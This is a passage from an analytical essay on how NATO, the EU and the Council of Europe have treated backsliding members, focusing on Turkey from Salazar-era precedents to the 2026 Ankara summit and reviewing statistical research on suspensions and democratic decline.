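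Lawyers disagree about whether the allies could expel a member. *Married for Life?*, an article for the Michigan Journal of International Law, notes that if the allies met to review the treaty, the accused country could veto its own removal. Just Security argues that the general law of treaties could allow expulsion despite the veto. If a country violates a provision that is essential to a treaty's purpose, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty with that country, without its consent. This rule of "material breach" comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Turkey has not joined, but an opinion article in the Greek newspaper To Vima argues that the rule largely reflects customary law, which applies to Turkey too.

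The allies have never tried this, and one sympathetic government among the other 31 could block it, just as one could block a finding under Article 7. They would also have to show that democracy is essential to the treaty's purpose, even though Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed. Just Security cites later declarations in which the allies reaffirmed democratic principles. These strengthen the case, but the allies' treatment of dictatorships within NATO weakens it.

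### How did NATO treat its earlier dictatorships?

António Salazar had ruled Portugal for 17 years when it became a founding member of NATO. Canada had misgivings, but the allies wanted to use the Azores, Portuguese islands where aircraft could refuel between America and Europe. The islands also gave Salazar leverage over the United States. In 1961 the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal at the United Nations over its rule in Angola and restricted the use of American weapons there. When the American lease in the Azores ran out at the end of 1962, Salazar declined to renew it but let the Americans stay, and Washington toned down its criticism.

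Portuguese officers who were tired of the colonial wars overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974, and communists joined the provisional government. Within months, Portugal's NATO allies were withholding secret documents from it and had arranged for it to stay away from the group that discussed nuclear policy. They had not imposed such limits on the dictatorship. They feared that secrets would reach Moscow, and for a time that risk was greater under a government moving towards free elections than it had been under Salazar.

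A group of colonels seized power in Greece in April 1967. The United States stopped delivering heavy weapons such as tanks and aircraft but kept supplying lighter ones. It resumed some heavy deliveries after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and lifted the embargo entirely in September 1970, although the colonels had held no election. In 1972 it stationed warships near Athens. Danish and Norwegian ministers criticised the regime at NATO meetings, but most of their colleagues regarded it as an internal Greek affair. The United States did punish an ally for repression, but only partially, and it stopped when Greece seemed more useful.

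The Turkish army took power on 12 September 1980, after years of street violence between left and right. The generals dissolved parliament, banned the political parties, detained hundreds of thousands of people and hanged about fifty. Turkey's place in NATO did not change. Greece had left NATO's military command in 1974, and Turkey had blocked its return. Five weeks after the coup, the generals let Greece back in, which was a considerable favour to the alliance. American military aid to Turkey roughly tripled between 1980 and 1984.

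In *NATO members are supposed to be democratic. What happens when Turkey isn't?* (Good Authority, 2016), Michael Poznansky and Keith Carter compare these histories using the Polity index, a standard measure of democracy. The index runs from −10 to +10, and political scientists commonly treat +7 as the threshold for a stable democracy. Portugal and Turkey both fell far below +7 at various times without losing their membership. The article draws on research by Poznansky and John Owen, who found that the United States is much less likely to abandon a dictator when his opponents might bring in a rival ideology, which during the Cold War was communism. Poznansky and Carter thought in 2016 that political Islam and tension with Russia gave Washington similar reasons to overlook what was happening in Turkey.

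### Why did the Council of Europe act when NATO did not?

Some of the same governments took a much harder line in the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece before the European Commission of Human Rights. After two years of hearing witnesses, the commission found that the colonels had faced no emergency that justified suspending rights and that the Greek police practised torture. In December 1969 the Council of Europe's foreign ministers met in Paris to vote on Greece's membership. Greece withdrew before the vote because it could see that it would lose. It returned in November 1974, after the colonels had fallen.

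In July 1982 Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden brought a similar case against Turkey. It ended in December 1985 with a settlement in which Turkey promised to lift martial law within 18 months and report on its progress. Turkey did not have to admit to torture, and human rights groups thought the terms far too weak. The government lifted martial law in the last provinces in July 1987, roughly on time, although emergency rule replaced it in parts of the Kurdish south-east. This is modest evidence of restraint, since Turkey kept its commitment, but it had already begun lifting martial law province by province before the settlement.

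Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands belonged to both NATO and the Council of Europe, so their attitude to dictatorship cannot explain why the two organisations treated the Greek colonels differently. They had different options in each. Any state in the Council could bring a case without asking the others, and investigators then established the facts. If a country left the Council, the other members lost no bases or army divisions. The United States, which most wanted to keep Greece and Turkey content, was not a member. In NATO, any proposal to penalise the colonels would have needed American consent and would have put the defence of the Mediterranean at risk.

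The Greek withdrawal hurt the colonels' reputation and gave their opponents abroad a cause, but they held power for another four and a half years. They fell in July 1974, after backing a coup in Cyprus that provoked a Turkish invasion they could not resist.

In recent years the Council of Europe has also been cautious about Turkey. In 2019 its human rights court ordered the release of Osman Kavala, a businessman and philanthropist whom Turkey had jailed in 2017. Turkey kept him in prison, and in 2022 the court found that Turkey had broken its duty to obey the judgment. The Council's ministers could have suspended Turkey, but over the next three years they only passed resolutions. The Council did expel Russia in 2022 for invading Ukraine, the first time it had expelled a member.

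### What has happened in Turkey since 2013?

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won power in a free election in 2002. In 2013 the police broke up large protests that had begun over plans to build on a park in Istanbul. At the end of that year the government removed police officers and prosecutors who were investigating ministers' families for corruption.

On 15 July 2016 part of the army tried to overthrow Erdoğan. The purge that followed went far beyond the plotters. Good Authority reported that within three months the government had detained as many as 50,000 people. By the time the state of emergency ended in July 2018, the government had dismissed more than 120,000 soldiers, teachers, judges and other public employees. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, 51 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that abolished the office of prime minister,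 put the president in charge of the cabinet and gave him and his parliamentary majority control over appointments to the council that supervises judges.

Elections could still go against the government. The AKP did badly in the 2024 local elections, and Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul from the opposition Republican People's Party (CHP), became the most likely challenger for the presidency. Police arrested him on 19 March 2025, the day after his university cancelled the degree he needed to run for president. The Bulwark's *The One Word Trump Won't Say in Turkey*, published in July 2026, reports that the authorities had detained, removed or replaced 45 other CHP mayors since the 2024 elections. In spring 2026 a court annulled the party congress that chose the CHP's leader, Özgür Özel, and gave the post back to his predecessor, who had lost the 2023 presidential election to Erdoğan. The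 police then raided the party's headquarters.

After the 2016 coup attempt, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, warned that Turkey's NATO membership was under scrutiny. Nothing came of the warning, and the allies went on arming Turkey. In January 2024 the United States approved the sale of F-16 fighters for $23 billion, one day after Turkey completed its approval of Sweden's NATO membership. In October 2025, seven months after İmamoğlu's arrest, Britain agreed to sell Turkey 20 Typhoon fighters for about £8 billion. The Trump administration has since announced the sale of engines for a fighter that Turkey is building itself.

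By the definitions used here, most of this is accommodation. Fighter jets are of little use against protesters, and Turkey would have had an air force without them. But a prime minister who flies to Ankara to sign such a contract gives Turkey's president a diplomatic success, which he can use at home as evidence that the arrests have had no consequences for him abroad.

### What did allies punish Turkey for?

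The table lists the main penalties that Turkey's allies, or the European organisations that many of them belong to, have imposed on it since 1974, and the outcome of each.

| What Turkey did | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invaded Cyprus, 1974 | The US Congress stopped arms deliveries in February 1975 | Turkey restricted American bases; Congress ended the embargo in 1978; Turkish troops stayed |
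| Military coup, 1980 | The European Community, the EU's predecessor, froze an aid package | The generals allowed a restricted election in 1983 |
| Purge and new constitution, 2016–17 | The EU cut its aid to Turkey as a candidate for membership | The government reversed neither |
| Held an American pastor, 2016–18 | The United States sanctioned two ministers and raised metal tariffs in August 2018 | A court freed him in October 2018 |
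| Took delivery of Russian missiles, 2019 | The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 and imposed sanctions in 2020 | Turkey kept the missiles |
| Attacked Kurdish forces in Syria, 2019 | France, Germany, Norway and others halted arms sales | Turkish troops stayed |
| Jailed Istanbul's mayor, 2025 | Germany held up a fighter sale for about three months | The sale went ahead and the mayor stayed in jail |

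Individual governments and the EU, not NATO, imposed these penalties. They did not need the alliance's consent, because each ally decides for itself what weapons it sells. The consensus rule protects Turkey from expulsion but not from an arms embargo, so it cannot explain why the heaviest embargoes were over Cyprus and Russian missiles rather than democracy.

Congress stopped arms shipments to Turkey in 1975, when the country had an elected government, but American aid began to grow after the military abolished democracy in 1980. This was partly because Turkey had become more valuable to the United States. The United States lost its main ally in Iran, which borders Turkey, in the revolution of 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year. In 1975 Congress had also been responding to Greek-American voters, whereas few American voters had ties to the Turks whom the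 generals imprisoned.

The dispute over Russian missiles has had the longest-lasting consequences. Turkey was buying the American F-35 stealth fighter and making parts for it when it also bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. Washington feared that the S-400's radar would gather data on how to detect the F-35. When the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, and in December 2020 it imposed sanctions on the state agency that buys Turkey's weapons.

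Both measures were still in force at the beginning of December 2026, though President Trump wants to end them. On 7 July he announced in Ankara that the sanctions would be lifted, and called Turkey "much more loyal" than other countries he would expect to be loyal (Pamuk and Hayatsever 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the missiles and would receive the F-35 (Holland and Pamuk 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). Turkey's defence ministry did not immediately confirm this, and two days later its officials said only that talks on the sanctions and the aircraft would continue (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*). The two governments have discussed sending the missiles to a third country, but it is unclear whether Russia, which attaches conditions to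 its arms exports, would accept that.

Trump cannot approve the sale of F-35s to Turkey alone, because a 2019 law forbids it while Turkey has the Russian S-400 missile system. The law's conditions concern Russian weapons. In 2018 three senators had proposed blocking the F-35 partly because of Turkey's "disregard for the rule of law", according to Brookings' *An inconvenient truth* (2018), but Congress did not make that a condition. Turkey could therefore qualify for the aircraft by sending its S-400s abroad, even if Erdoğan's main rival remained in prison.

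If this agreement holds, the penalty will have worked after seven years and will count as restraint. The United States took away aircraft that Turkey wanted and could not buy elsewhere, and it stated in law what Turkey had to do to get them back. The loss was also permanent enough to hurt Turkey, which had planned to buy about a hundred. The EU's freeze on Hungarian money combined the same elements. But Trump is friendly with Erdoğan and wants to sell the aircraft, so Turkey may get them by conceding less than Congress intended.

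The case of the American pastor Andrew Brunson suggests that allies can sometimes influence Turkish courts. Turkey had held him for almost two years on terrorism charges when the United States sanctioned the justice and interior ministers and doubled its tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium. The lira, already weak, fell sharply. Ten weeks later a court convicted Brunson but let him go home. His release did not threaten the government's hold on power, but freeing İmamoğlu might have led to Erdoğan losing the presidency, so the same pressure would probably not have been enough.

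Germany, which helps to build the Typhoon and can veto its export, is the main exception to the pattern. In April 2025 the German press reported that the outgoing government had blocked the sale to Turkey because of İmamoğlu's arrest. A new government approved it in July. The EU's cuts in aid are another exception, but they were small compared with the €6 billion that the EU promised from 2016 to support Syrian refugees in Turkey. In return, Turkey stopped most of them from crossing to Greece.

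The record mostly fits the rule that allies punish disloyalty abroad and tolerate repression at home, except that the allies acted when Turkey harmed their own interests or citizens, whatever Erdoğan's attitude to the alliance. The S-400 endangered an American aircraft, and Brunson, whom Turkey jailed, was an American citizen. Few of the people Erdoğan has jailed have a foreign government that considers them its responsibility.

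### The Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. The governor's office banned all public events in the city from 28 June to 10 July, according to Bianet's *Ankara summit set to 'shape NATO 3.0 transformation'*. Green (2026), in *NATO summit exposes Turkey’s continued democratic backsliding*, reports that before the meeting the authorities arrested at least 225 people for alleged membership of armed terrorist organisations, and that those arrested included journalists, a comedian and a prominent gay rights activist. The Bulwark puts the number at more than 300. Turkish officials said the operations targeted militants and were unrelated to the summit.

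On the eve of the meeting, a Dutch journalist asked NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, whether Ankara was still the best place for a summit of liberal democracies and whether the leaders should raise the arrests with Erdoğan. According to NATO's transcript (2026), Rutte answered that "democracy is more than elections" and also requires free media and the right to demonstrate. He added that the media should be able to attend major events in person. This was a mild hint, since several independent Turkish journalists had failed to get accreditation, although Bianet's headline blamed NATO for that. Rutte did not mention Turkey or say what the leaders should do. When a Turkish journalist then asked how important Turkey was to NATO, he praised its armed forces, arms industry and leadership.

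In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, the leaders, Erdoğan included, described NATO as an "Alliance of free and democratic nations".

Gumrukcu and Hayatsever (2026), in *NATO’s Rutte stresses democratic rights after Turkey’s pre‑summit crackdown*, write that Turkey's allies have grown silent about human rights there in recent years, and that some critics of Erdoğan believe this silence has enabled his authoritarian turn. The Bulwark attributes the silence to the allies' other needs. Turkey has supported Ukraine, helped negotiate safe passage for grain ships in the Black Sea, and built an arms industry that Europe wants for its own rearmament. European leaders also hoped that Erdoğan's friendship with Trump would keep the American president in a good mood at the summit, which gave allies that depend on the United States another reason to indulge Turkey.

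Some governments may have spoken to Erdoğan in private. Alon Ben-Meir, a former fellow at New York University who has mediated in talks involving Turkey, told Green that this was likely and that Erdoğan can only be influenced "on the sidelines". Outsiders cannot check whether these conversations took place. Private criticism also loses much of its force when the same leaders pose for photographs with him.

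The choice of Ankara to host a NATO summit is harder to excuse than the failure to suspend Turkey. Allied leaders confirmed Turkey as the next host in The Hague in June 2025, three months after İmamoğlu's arrest. Because NATO decides by consensus, it is nearly impossible to penalise Turkey, but any single ally can also refuse it a favour. No government publicly objected to Turkey as host. Doing so would have risked a quarrel with Turkey, and perhaps Turkish obstruction on some other question, but it would not have endangered anyone's defence.

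### Is it better to keep a backsliding member inside?

Defenders of the allies' patience accept that Turkey has become less democratic, but argue that expelling it would make things worse for both the alliance and Turkish democrats. Turkey controls the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean and could turn to Russia for weapons and support, as it already has once. After expulsion, it would have nothing further to lose by offending the alliance. Slawomir Uss, a Polish lawyer whom Green interviewed, applies this argument to both NATO and the EU. He wants to keep Turkey active in NATO because Poland's security depends on the alliance's strength, and he does not believe that ending the EU membership talks would help human rights.

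Jorge Benitez of the Atlantic Council, quoted by Just Security, says NATO's leaders tend to "wait out the misbehaving national leaders" until a better government returns. History seems to offer some support for this approach. Greece restored democracy in 1974, Portugal held free elections in 1975 and 1976, and Turkey's generals allowed an election in 1983 that their preferred party lost. All three countries were in NATO at the time.

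But the alliance did little to bring these changes about. The Greek colonels fell because of their failure in Cyprus and the Portuguese dictatorship because of its African wars, while the Turkish generals had said from the beginning that they would hand power back to civilians. Membership may have helped afterwards by giving officers a respectable job outside politics, but three cases are too few to show this, so political scientists have studied larger samples. Unlike Erdoğan, the colonels and Salazar's successor could not claim to have won a fair election. Erdoğan, who has led Turkey for 23 years, has won several elections and uses the courts to decide whom he will face in the next one, which makes it harder for the allies to wait for him to lose power.

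Turkey has also used its NATO membership to change the law of a democracy. Sweden applied to join in May 2022 and needed Turkey's consent, which Turkey delayed for about twenty months. In that time Sweden tightened its anti-terrorism laws, which Turkey wanted it to use against Kurdish militants, and ended the restrictions on arms exports to Turkey that it had imposed over Syria. The democracies in NATO were not using their own membership to change Turkey's laws during this period.

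The allies could penalise Turkey without expelling it or disrupting their defence plans, for example by delaying arms sales, holding summits elsewhere or criticising the arrests by name. Brookings observed in 2018 that the North Atlantic Council had more than a dozen committees but none that dealt with democratic backsliding. It proposed a committee on governance or an ombudsperson to whom members could take complaints. Creating either would have required consensus, so Turkey could have vetoed it, as could Hungary or Poland at the time.

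The argument that criticism would drive Turkey towards Russia is also weaker than it looks. Turkey bought Russia's S-400 missiles when its allies were doing little about its courts, and it kept them after being punished for buying them. According to Green, it now appears to be reducing its dependence on Moscow for trade and energy. Its choices between Russia and the West seem to depend more on prices, weapons and the war in Syria than on what its allies say about its judges. Severe penalties might still push it towards Russia, since a government fighting for survival would look for protection wherever it could find it.

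İmamoğlu made the opposite case from prison shortly before the summit, arguing that a democratic Turkey would be a much stronger and more reliable partner, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ekrem İmamoğlu'ndan 'NATO Zirvesi' açıklaması* (2026). The S-400 affair gives him some support, because a president with few checks on his power could more easily make a purchase that deprived the country of its best aircraft. But Turkey was a democracy when it invaded Cyprus, and its voters strongly approved. Allied governments have to plan for the next few years, and so far they have preferred the Turkish government they know. Ben-Meir thinks that before Turkey's next presidential election, due in 2028, the allies should press Erdoğan to release political prisoners.

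## What do studies of many countries show?

Greece, Portugal and Turkey returned to elected government while in NATO, but Argentina and Brazil did so outside it in the 1980s. Researchers have to compare many members with many non-members over many years to learn whether membership makes a difference. Nearly all the countries in their samples are weaker than their partners combined, so the results apply more directly to members like Hungary and Turkey than to the United States.

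### Do democratic organisations help new democracies survive?

Jon Pevehouse, an American political scientist, published influential statistical tests of this question in 2002. He scored each country by the most democratic regional organisation it belonged to, based on the average democracy score of the other members. In data from 1950 to 1992, countries in more democratic regional organisations were more likely to become democracies, and new democracies in such organisations tended to last longer. Pevehouse explained this partly by pressure, since fellow members can isolate a government that abolishes elections. He also argued that membership reassures generals and business owners, who have less to fear from elected politicians if the country has accepted outside rules.

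Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen later distinguished two possible interpretations of Pevehouse's results. A young democracy may last another year because nobody happened to attempt a coup, or because it is settled enough that a coup is no longer a serious danger. They found that international organisations help democracies become settled, mainly by building up the capacity of their institutions. They found no sign that organisations can save a democracy that is not yet settled. They attributed this to most organisations being unable to use force against plotters.

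Both results concern elected governments that mostly want outside help, because the threat to them comes from soldiers or rebels. When an elected government is dismantling the courts, the organisation has to work against the people who represent that country at its meetings. These results are therefore weak evidence that partners can restrain an unwilling government.

### Can membership make backsliding more likely?

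In a 2020 article on the unintended consequences of democracy promotion, Anna Meyerrose, a political scientist at Arizona State University, compared new democracies after the Cold War. She found that those belonging to more of the organisations that promote democracy were more likely to backslide. She argued that these organisations support elections and executives but neglect parliaments and parties. Presidents and ministers gain power at home because they negotiate the international rules. Those rules also limit how much parties can differ on economic policy, so politicians may compete by attacking minorities or the political system instead.

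Meyerrose's *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In* (2026) extends the test to 81 countries that were democracies in 1996, including the United States, and follows them to 2022. She measures backsliding as the change in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index over five years. Her main explanatory variable is the number of powerful organisations a country belonged to at the start of those five years. She counts three kinds of power: governments taking binding decisions together ("pooling"), the organisation's own staff or judges deciding without them ("delegation"), and authority over many areas of policy.

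Democracy declined more over the next five years in countries that belonged to more organisations with strong pooling, when old and new democracies were analysed together. For the other two kinds of power, the relationship was clear only among new democracies, unless she allowed seven years for the effect to appear. Membership of weak organisations, which cannot make binding decisions or cannot enforce them, made no measurable difference. Members of strong pooling organisations also tended to have weaker checks on the executive by parliaments, courts and constitutions, as her theory predicts.

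The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Meyerrose estimates that one more membership lowers a country's score over five years by between 0.06 and 0.37, and compares this with Hungary's total fall of 0.43 from 2009 to 2022. But the largest five-year fall by any country in her data was 0.35, so one more membership cannot typically lower a country's score by 0.37. The estimate may reflect how she scaled the variables, and the comparison with Hungary probably greatly exaggerates the effect.

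She does not claim that international organisations are bad for democracy in general. When she includes dictatorships and compares levels of democracy instead of changes, she finds, as earlier researchers did, that members of powerful organisations are more democratic than other countries. Both results can be true, because organisations may help a dictatorship become a democracy, or simply attract democracies, and later make it easier for an elected leader to escape domestic checks.

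The argument about pooling applies to the leader of an AI coalition as well as its weaker members. A president who decides AI policy in closed meetings of an international board could tell Congress that the terms were already settled. In MacAskill's plan, the American government would also hold a majority of the votes, so it could present its own preference as an obligation it owed its allies. Meyerrose's data include no organisation of that kind, but the mechanism does not depend on the member being weak.

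Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023), in *The International Liberal Foundations of Democratic Backsliding*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They study 97 democracies from 1992 to 2021 and count a backsliding episode when a country's Electoral Democracy Index falls by a total of at least 0.10. Episodes were more likely in countries that had integrated further into the American-led economic and political order. The relationship was stronger where governing parties rejected pluralism, for example by treating opponents as illegitimate.

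They give three reasons why integration might help an aspiring autocrat. Aid, investment and trade give him money to reward supporters. He can blame foreign institutions for problems even while he takes their money. Finally, his partners hesitate to punish him because they expect integration to make his country more democratic in time and do not want to drive it away. This last reason describes accommodation and fits the EU's long patience with Orbán.

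Hafner-Burton and Schneider acknowledge that the statistics cannot show which of these mechanisms was at work. They look for the mechanisms in a case study of Hungary, where all three are easy to find. But Hungary received unusually large transfers for its size, and few other governing parties had an alliance like the EPP to protect them, as Fidesz did. The case shows that the mechanisms can operate together, but not how often they do.

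### Has NATO made its members more democratic?

NATO fits Meyerrose's theory less well than the EU does, because it has authority over few areas of policy and its members decide by consensus. Researchers have mostly studied whether joining NATO strengthens democracy. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in a 2001 article that it does not. During the Cold War, the alliance kept dictatorships as members, and membership did not prevent the coups in Greece and Turkey. He also doubted that the prospect of joining had done much to strengthen democracy in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which joined in 1999, because they were already committed to it for their own reasons.

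Poast and Alexandra Chinchilla returned to the question in 2020, studying the seven countries that joined NATO in 2004: Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. This enlargement gives NATO's defenders a better case than the Cold War does. From 1999, candidates had to report every year on their political and military reforms, and a country that wanted protection from Russia had a strong reason to satisfy the allies. The alliance also had leverage over candidates that it loses once they join, because it can refuse to admit a country but has no agreed way to remove one.

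The seven countries that joined NATO in 2004 cannot show how much NATO contributed to their reforms, because all seven were also preparing to join the EU. Five joined the EU that same year and the other two in 2007. The EU required much more detailed reforms and offered much more money. Even clear evidence of NATO's influence would show only that it can affect countries that want to join. Reiter's examples are old, but they are more relevant to restraint because they concern governments that were already members.

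### Which countries do organisations suspend?

A suspension is the temporary loss of some or all membership rights, such as voting or attending meetings. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have built the main dataset on suspensions. In an early conference paper, *The Punishment Phase* (2014), they identified 2,395 cases between 1981 and 2007 in which a country regressed politically in a given year. Organisations suspended the country in less than 1 per cent of them. In a typical year there were between 55 and 105 cases and about two suspensions.

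Their definition of regression is much broader than the definition of backsliding used here. It includes coups, rigged elections, human rights violations and politically motivated states of emergency, and the last two make up most of the cases. Many of the cases were therefore events that no organisation would have considered grounds for suspension. The low rate still shows that suspension is rare, but it is little guide to how organisations treat an elected government that slowly takes over the courts. Many of the best-known suspensions, such as those of Pakistan in 1999, Honduras in 2009 and Egypt in 2013, followed coups. A coup happens on a particular day, which gives the other members an obvious moment to act.

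A lack of legal authority does not explain why suspensions are rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas read 229 founding charters and found that only 18 contained both a rule on suspension and a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Five of those 18 organisations had suspended a member for political backsliding, and other organisations had done so without any such clause. The absence of a suspension clause in NATO's founding treaty therefore explains less about its treatment of Turkey than it seems to, because governments that want to suspend a member can often find a way.

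In this early analysis, countries whose democracy declined further were more likely to be suspended. A country that fell by two points on the 21-point Polity scale was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be suspended than one that improved by two, though that is a noticeable difference when the average risk is below 1 per cent. A country that had already been suspended and readmitted was 29 percentage points more likely to be suspended again, but this estimate rests on two countries. Larger populations, higher incomes and voting with the United States at the United Nations each seemed to make suspension slightly less likely, but none of these effects was statistically significant, so they could easily have arisen by chance.

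The published article that followed, *Credible Commitments?* (2019), found clearer evidence of protection in data from 1980 to 2010. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas concluded that the other members shield geopolitically important states, especially those with large oil reserves. They also found fewer suspensions in large organisations and in those whose voting rules let more members block a decision. The unanimity rule in Article 7 is one such rule.

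The two analyses together suggest that a country is safest when its partners need something it controls. Oil protects a country because a quarrel with their supplier would hurt importers, while a large population or a high income does not by itself give this protection. Supplying advanced AI or a defence guarantee could protect a member in the same way. The evidence on friendship with the United States is weaker, partly because voting at the United Nations is a crude measure of it. Turkey often votes differently from the United States there, but its allies still value its location and army.

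*Who Is Punished?* (Donno, 2010) found the same pattern for rigged elections in Latin America and the post-communist countries. Regional organisations were less likely to act against countries of high geopolitical importance. They were more likely to act when international observers had watched the election, and the content of the observers' reports influenced which penalty the organisations chose. Published findings make it harder for a reluctant government to say that the facts are unclear. The independent investigation of the Greek colonels' police probably had a similar effect on the Council of Europe in 1969.

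Researchers disagree on how many suspensions there have been. Grundsfeld, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, counts 96 by regional organisations alone between 1990 and 2022, while von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 104 by all organisations since 1939. The latter leave out suspensions for unpaid dues, which may explain part of the difference. Both totals are small for statistical analysis, and some countries appear several times because several organisations suspended them after the same coup.

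### Does suspension restore democracy?

In *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a January 2024 draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas study what happens to countries after an international organization suspends them. Their dataset covers suspensions from 1914 to 2022, but most of their tests cover shorter periods. They measure reputation with a commercial firm's ratings of how risky countries are for investors, which cover only 1984 to 2017 in their analysis.

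| Outcome | Result for suspended countries |
|---|---|
| Political risk score, from 0 to 100 (higher is safer) | 2.7 points lower |
| Investment rating, from 0 to 12 (higher is safer) | 0.28 points lower |
| Later sanctions by the UN Security Council | More likely |
| Later sanctions by regional organisations or individual countries | More likely |
| Level of democracy | No significant change |
| Time until the next election | No significant change |
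| Civil war | No significant change |
| Human rights | Worse |

The paper therefore shows no democratic recovery. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the worse human rights record probably reflects a situation that was already deteriorating, not harm from the suspension. They had no worldwide data on smaller steps, such as appointing a transitional government or promising to revise the constitution, so suspension may produce concessions that their tests miss. Hungary's 2023 judicial reform was a limited concession of this kind, though the EU used money to obtain it and did not suspend Hungary's membership rights.

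The loss of reputation is modest and uneven. The fall in the risk score is about a fifth of the usual variation among countries and years. It appeared in countries between democracy and dictatorship but not in full democracies, and in poorer countries but not in richer ones. Only certain countries are candidates for suspension, and a further test that tried to allow for this confirmed the effect on the risk score but not the one on the investment rating.

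Even the effect on the risk score may be partly due to the coup or rigged election that led to the suspension. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas try to separate the two by including a variable for whether a country had regressed that year, but it takes the same value for a small decline as for a military takeover. Their earlier work showed that organisations tend to suspend the worst offenders, so the suspended countries had probably done more to alarm investors than the others with the same value. The evidence on later sanctions has the same weakness. The UN imposed sanctions on Guinea-Bissau in May 2012, a month after three organisations had suspended it for a coup, and the coup may have prompted all four decisions.

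Partners can also threaten to leave an organisation themselves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, count close to 500 departures and suspensions since 1914 and find that they are rare and have not become more common. In a comment on the book, Robert Keohane highlights its finding that states carry out fewer than 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. Some of the other threats may have succeeded, but a government facing one would have reason to doubt that it will be carried out. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview with the two scholars, adds that states often return after they leave, which makes leaving less frightening to those who remain.

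### Did American allies backslide faster than other countries?

In November 2021 the New York Times journalist Max Fisher reported, using V-Dem data, that democracy had declined at nearly twice the rate in countries allied with the United States as in other countries over the previous decade. Among the American allies, democracy had declined steeply in Turkey, Hungary and the Philippines.

A comparison of averages like this one cannot show that the alliances caused the decline. American allies began the decade with higher scores, so they had further to fall. Meyerrose gives the same explanation for her finding that democracies with higher scores were more likely to decline in the following five years. Which group did worse also depends on whether the decline is measured in points or percentages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that allies fall from 0.80 to 0.72 and other countries from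 0.30 to 0.26. The allies lose twice as many points, but they lose 10 per cent of their score while the others lose 13 per cent.

These figures describe the 2010s. V-Dem now lists the United States as moving towards autocracy, so anyone repeating the comparison of allies and other countries would have to decide whether to include the alliance's leader. More recently, Debre and Sommerer (2023) find in *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* that most of the organisations still have democratic majorities, but that those made up only of democracies are disappearing as some of their European and Latin American members backslide. Each backsliding member then has a better chance of finding a protector, as Hungary and Poland did in each other.

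### How do countries' choices distort the comparison?

The hardest problem in this research is that countries choose which organisations to join, and organisations choose whom to admit. Suppose 100 countries have just become democracies. Democracy has a 90 per cent chance of surviving in the 60 countries where it has firm support, and a 50 per cent chance in the other 40. An organisation admits 50 of the firm democracies and 10 of the shaky ones, and membership has no effect. Among its 60 members, 45 firm and 5 shaky democracies survive, which is 83 per cent. Among the 40 countries outside, 9 firm and 15 shaky democracies survive, which is 60 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that membership raised the survival rate by 23 percentage points.

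The bias can also make membership look harmful. This could happen if shaky democracies are the keenest to join because they hope for protection, or if candidates improve their institutions to gain admission and slip back afterwards. Meyerrose tries to account for both by controlling for each country's democratic change over the previous five years, along with its wealth, growth, polarisation and the level of democracy in its region.

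Hafner-Burton and Schneider add a test with an instrumental variable, one that affects how far a country integrates but has no other influence on its democracy. Any change in democracy that follows from it must therefore come through integration. The method is powerful if such a variable exists, but researchers cannot prove from the data that it has no other influence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas instead estimate first which countries are likely to commit violations and then how suspension affects them. This helps only if the first step captures what distinguishes those countries. None of the datasets measures a government's private willingness to give up power, which may matter most.

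Counting only sanctions also misses the threats that worked, because no sanction followed. Suppose organisations threaten to suspend 20 governments. Fifteen back down, and the other 5 are suspended and never change. The record of suspensions would show 5 failures in 5 attempts, although 15 of the 20 threats worked. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas make this point. Their 2014 analysis counts the threats they could find as well as suspensions, but threats made in private leave no trace.

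This argument can explain only some of the record. Fear of suspension had not deterred the government in any of the 2,395 cases, since each began with a regression. Threats might have led some of those governments to retreat quickly, but there should then be some sign of a reversal, even where no sanction followed. Countries such as Turkey and Hungary instead went on dismantling checks on power for years while their partners expressed concern.

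Membership itself may also deter some authoritarian steps, as Prospect suggested in Orbán's case. Testing this would require a country very like Hungary that stayed outside the EU. Serbia is similar in some ways, but it has a different history of war, different parties and no comparable EU transfers, and it is still a candidate that wants to please Brussels.

### The missing case

Almost none of these samples contains a backsliding dominant member of a democratic alliance. The United States is one of Meyerrose's 81 countries, but it contributes only a few observations and the model treats it like the others. Meyerrose estimates the average effect of belonging to powerful organisations, which cannot show how an organisation's strongest member responds to pressure from the rest. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas predicted in 2014 that organisations would rarely suspend the world's leading power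 or its allies. They could test only the part about allies, because no organisation had suspended the leading power.

The usual measures of power, income per head and population, describe a country's wealth and size, not how much its partners depend on it. Luxembourg, for example, is among the richest countries in the world but does not dominate any other. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that suspension does not hurt the reputation of richer countries, but the richer half of their sample includes many small states that rely heavily on their neighbours. Although the finding suggests that sanctions would do even less to the United States, the data come from countries in a very different position.

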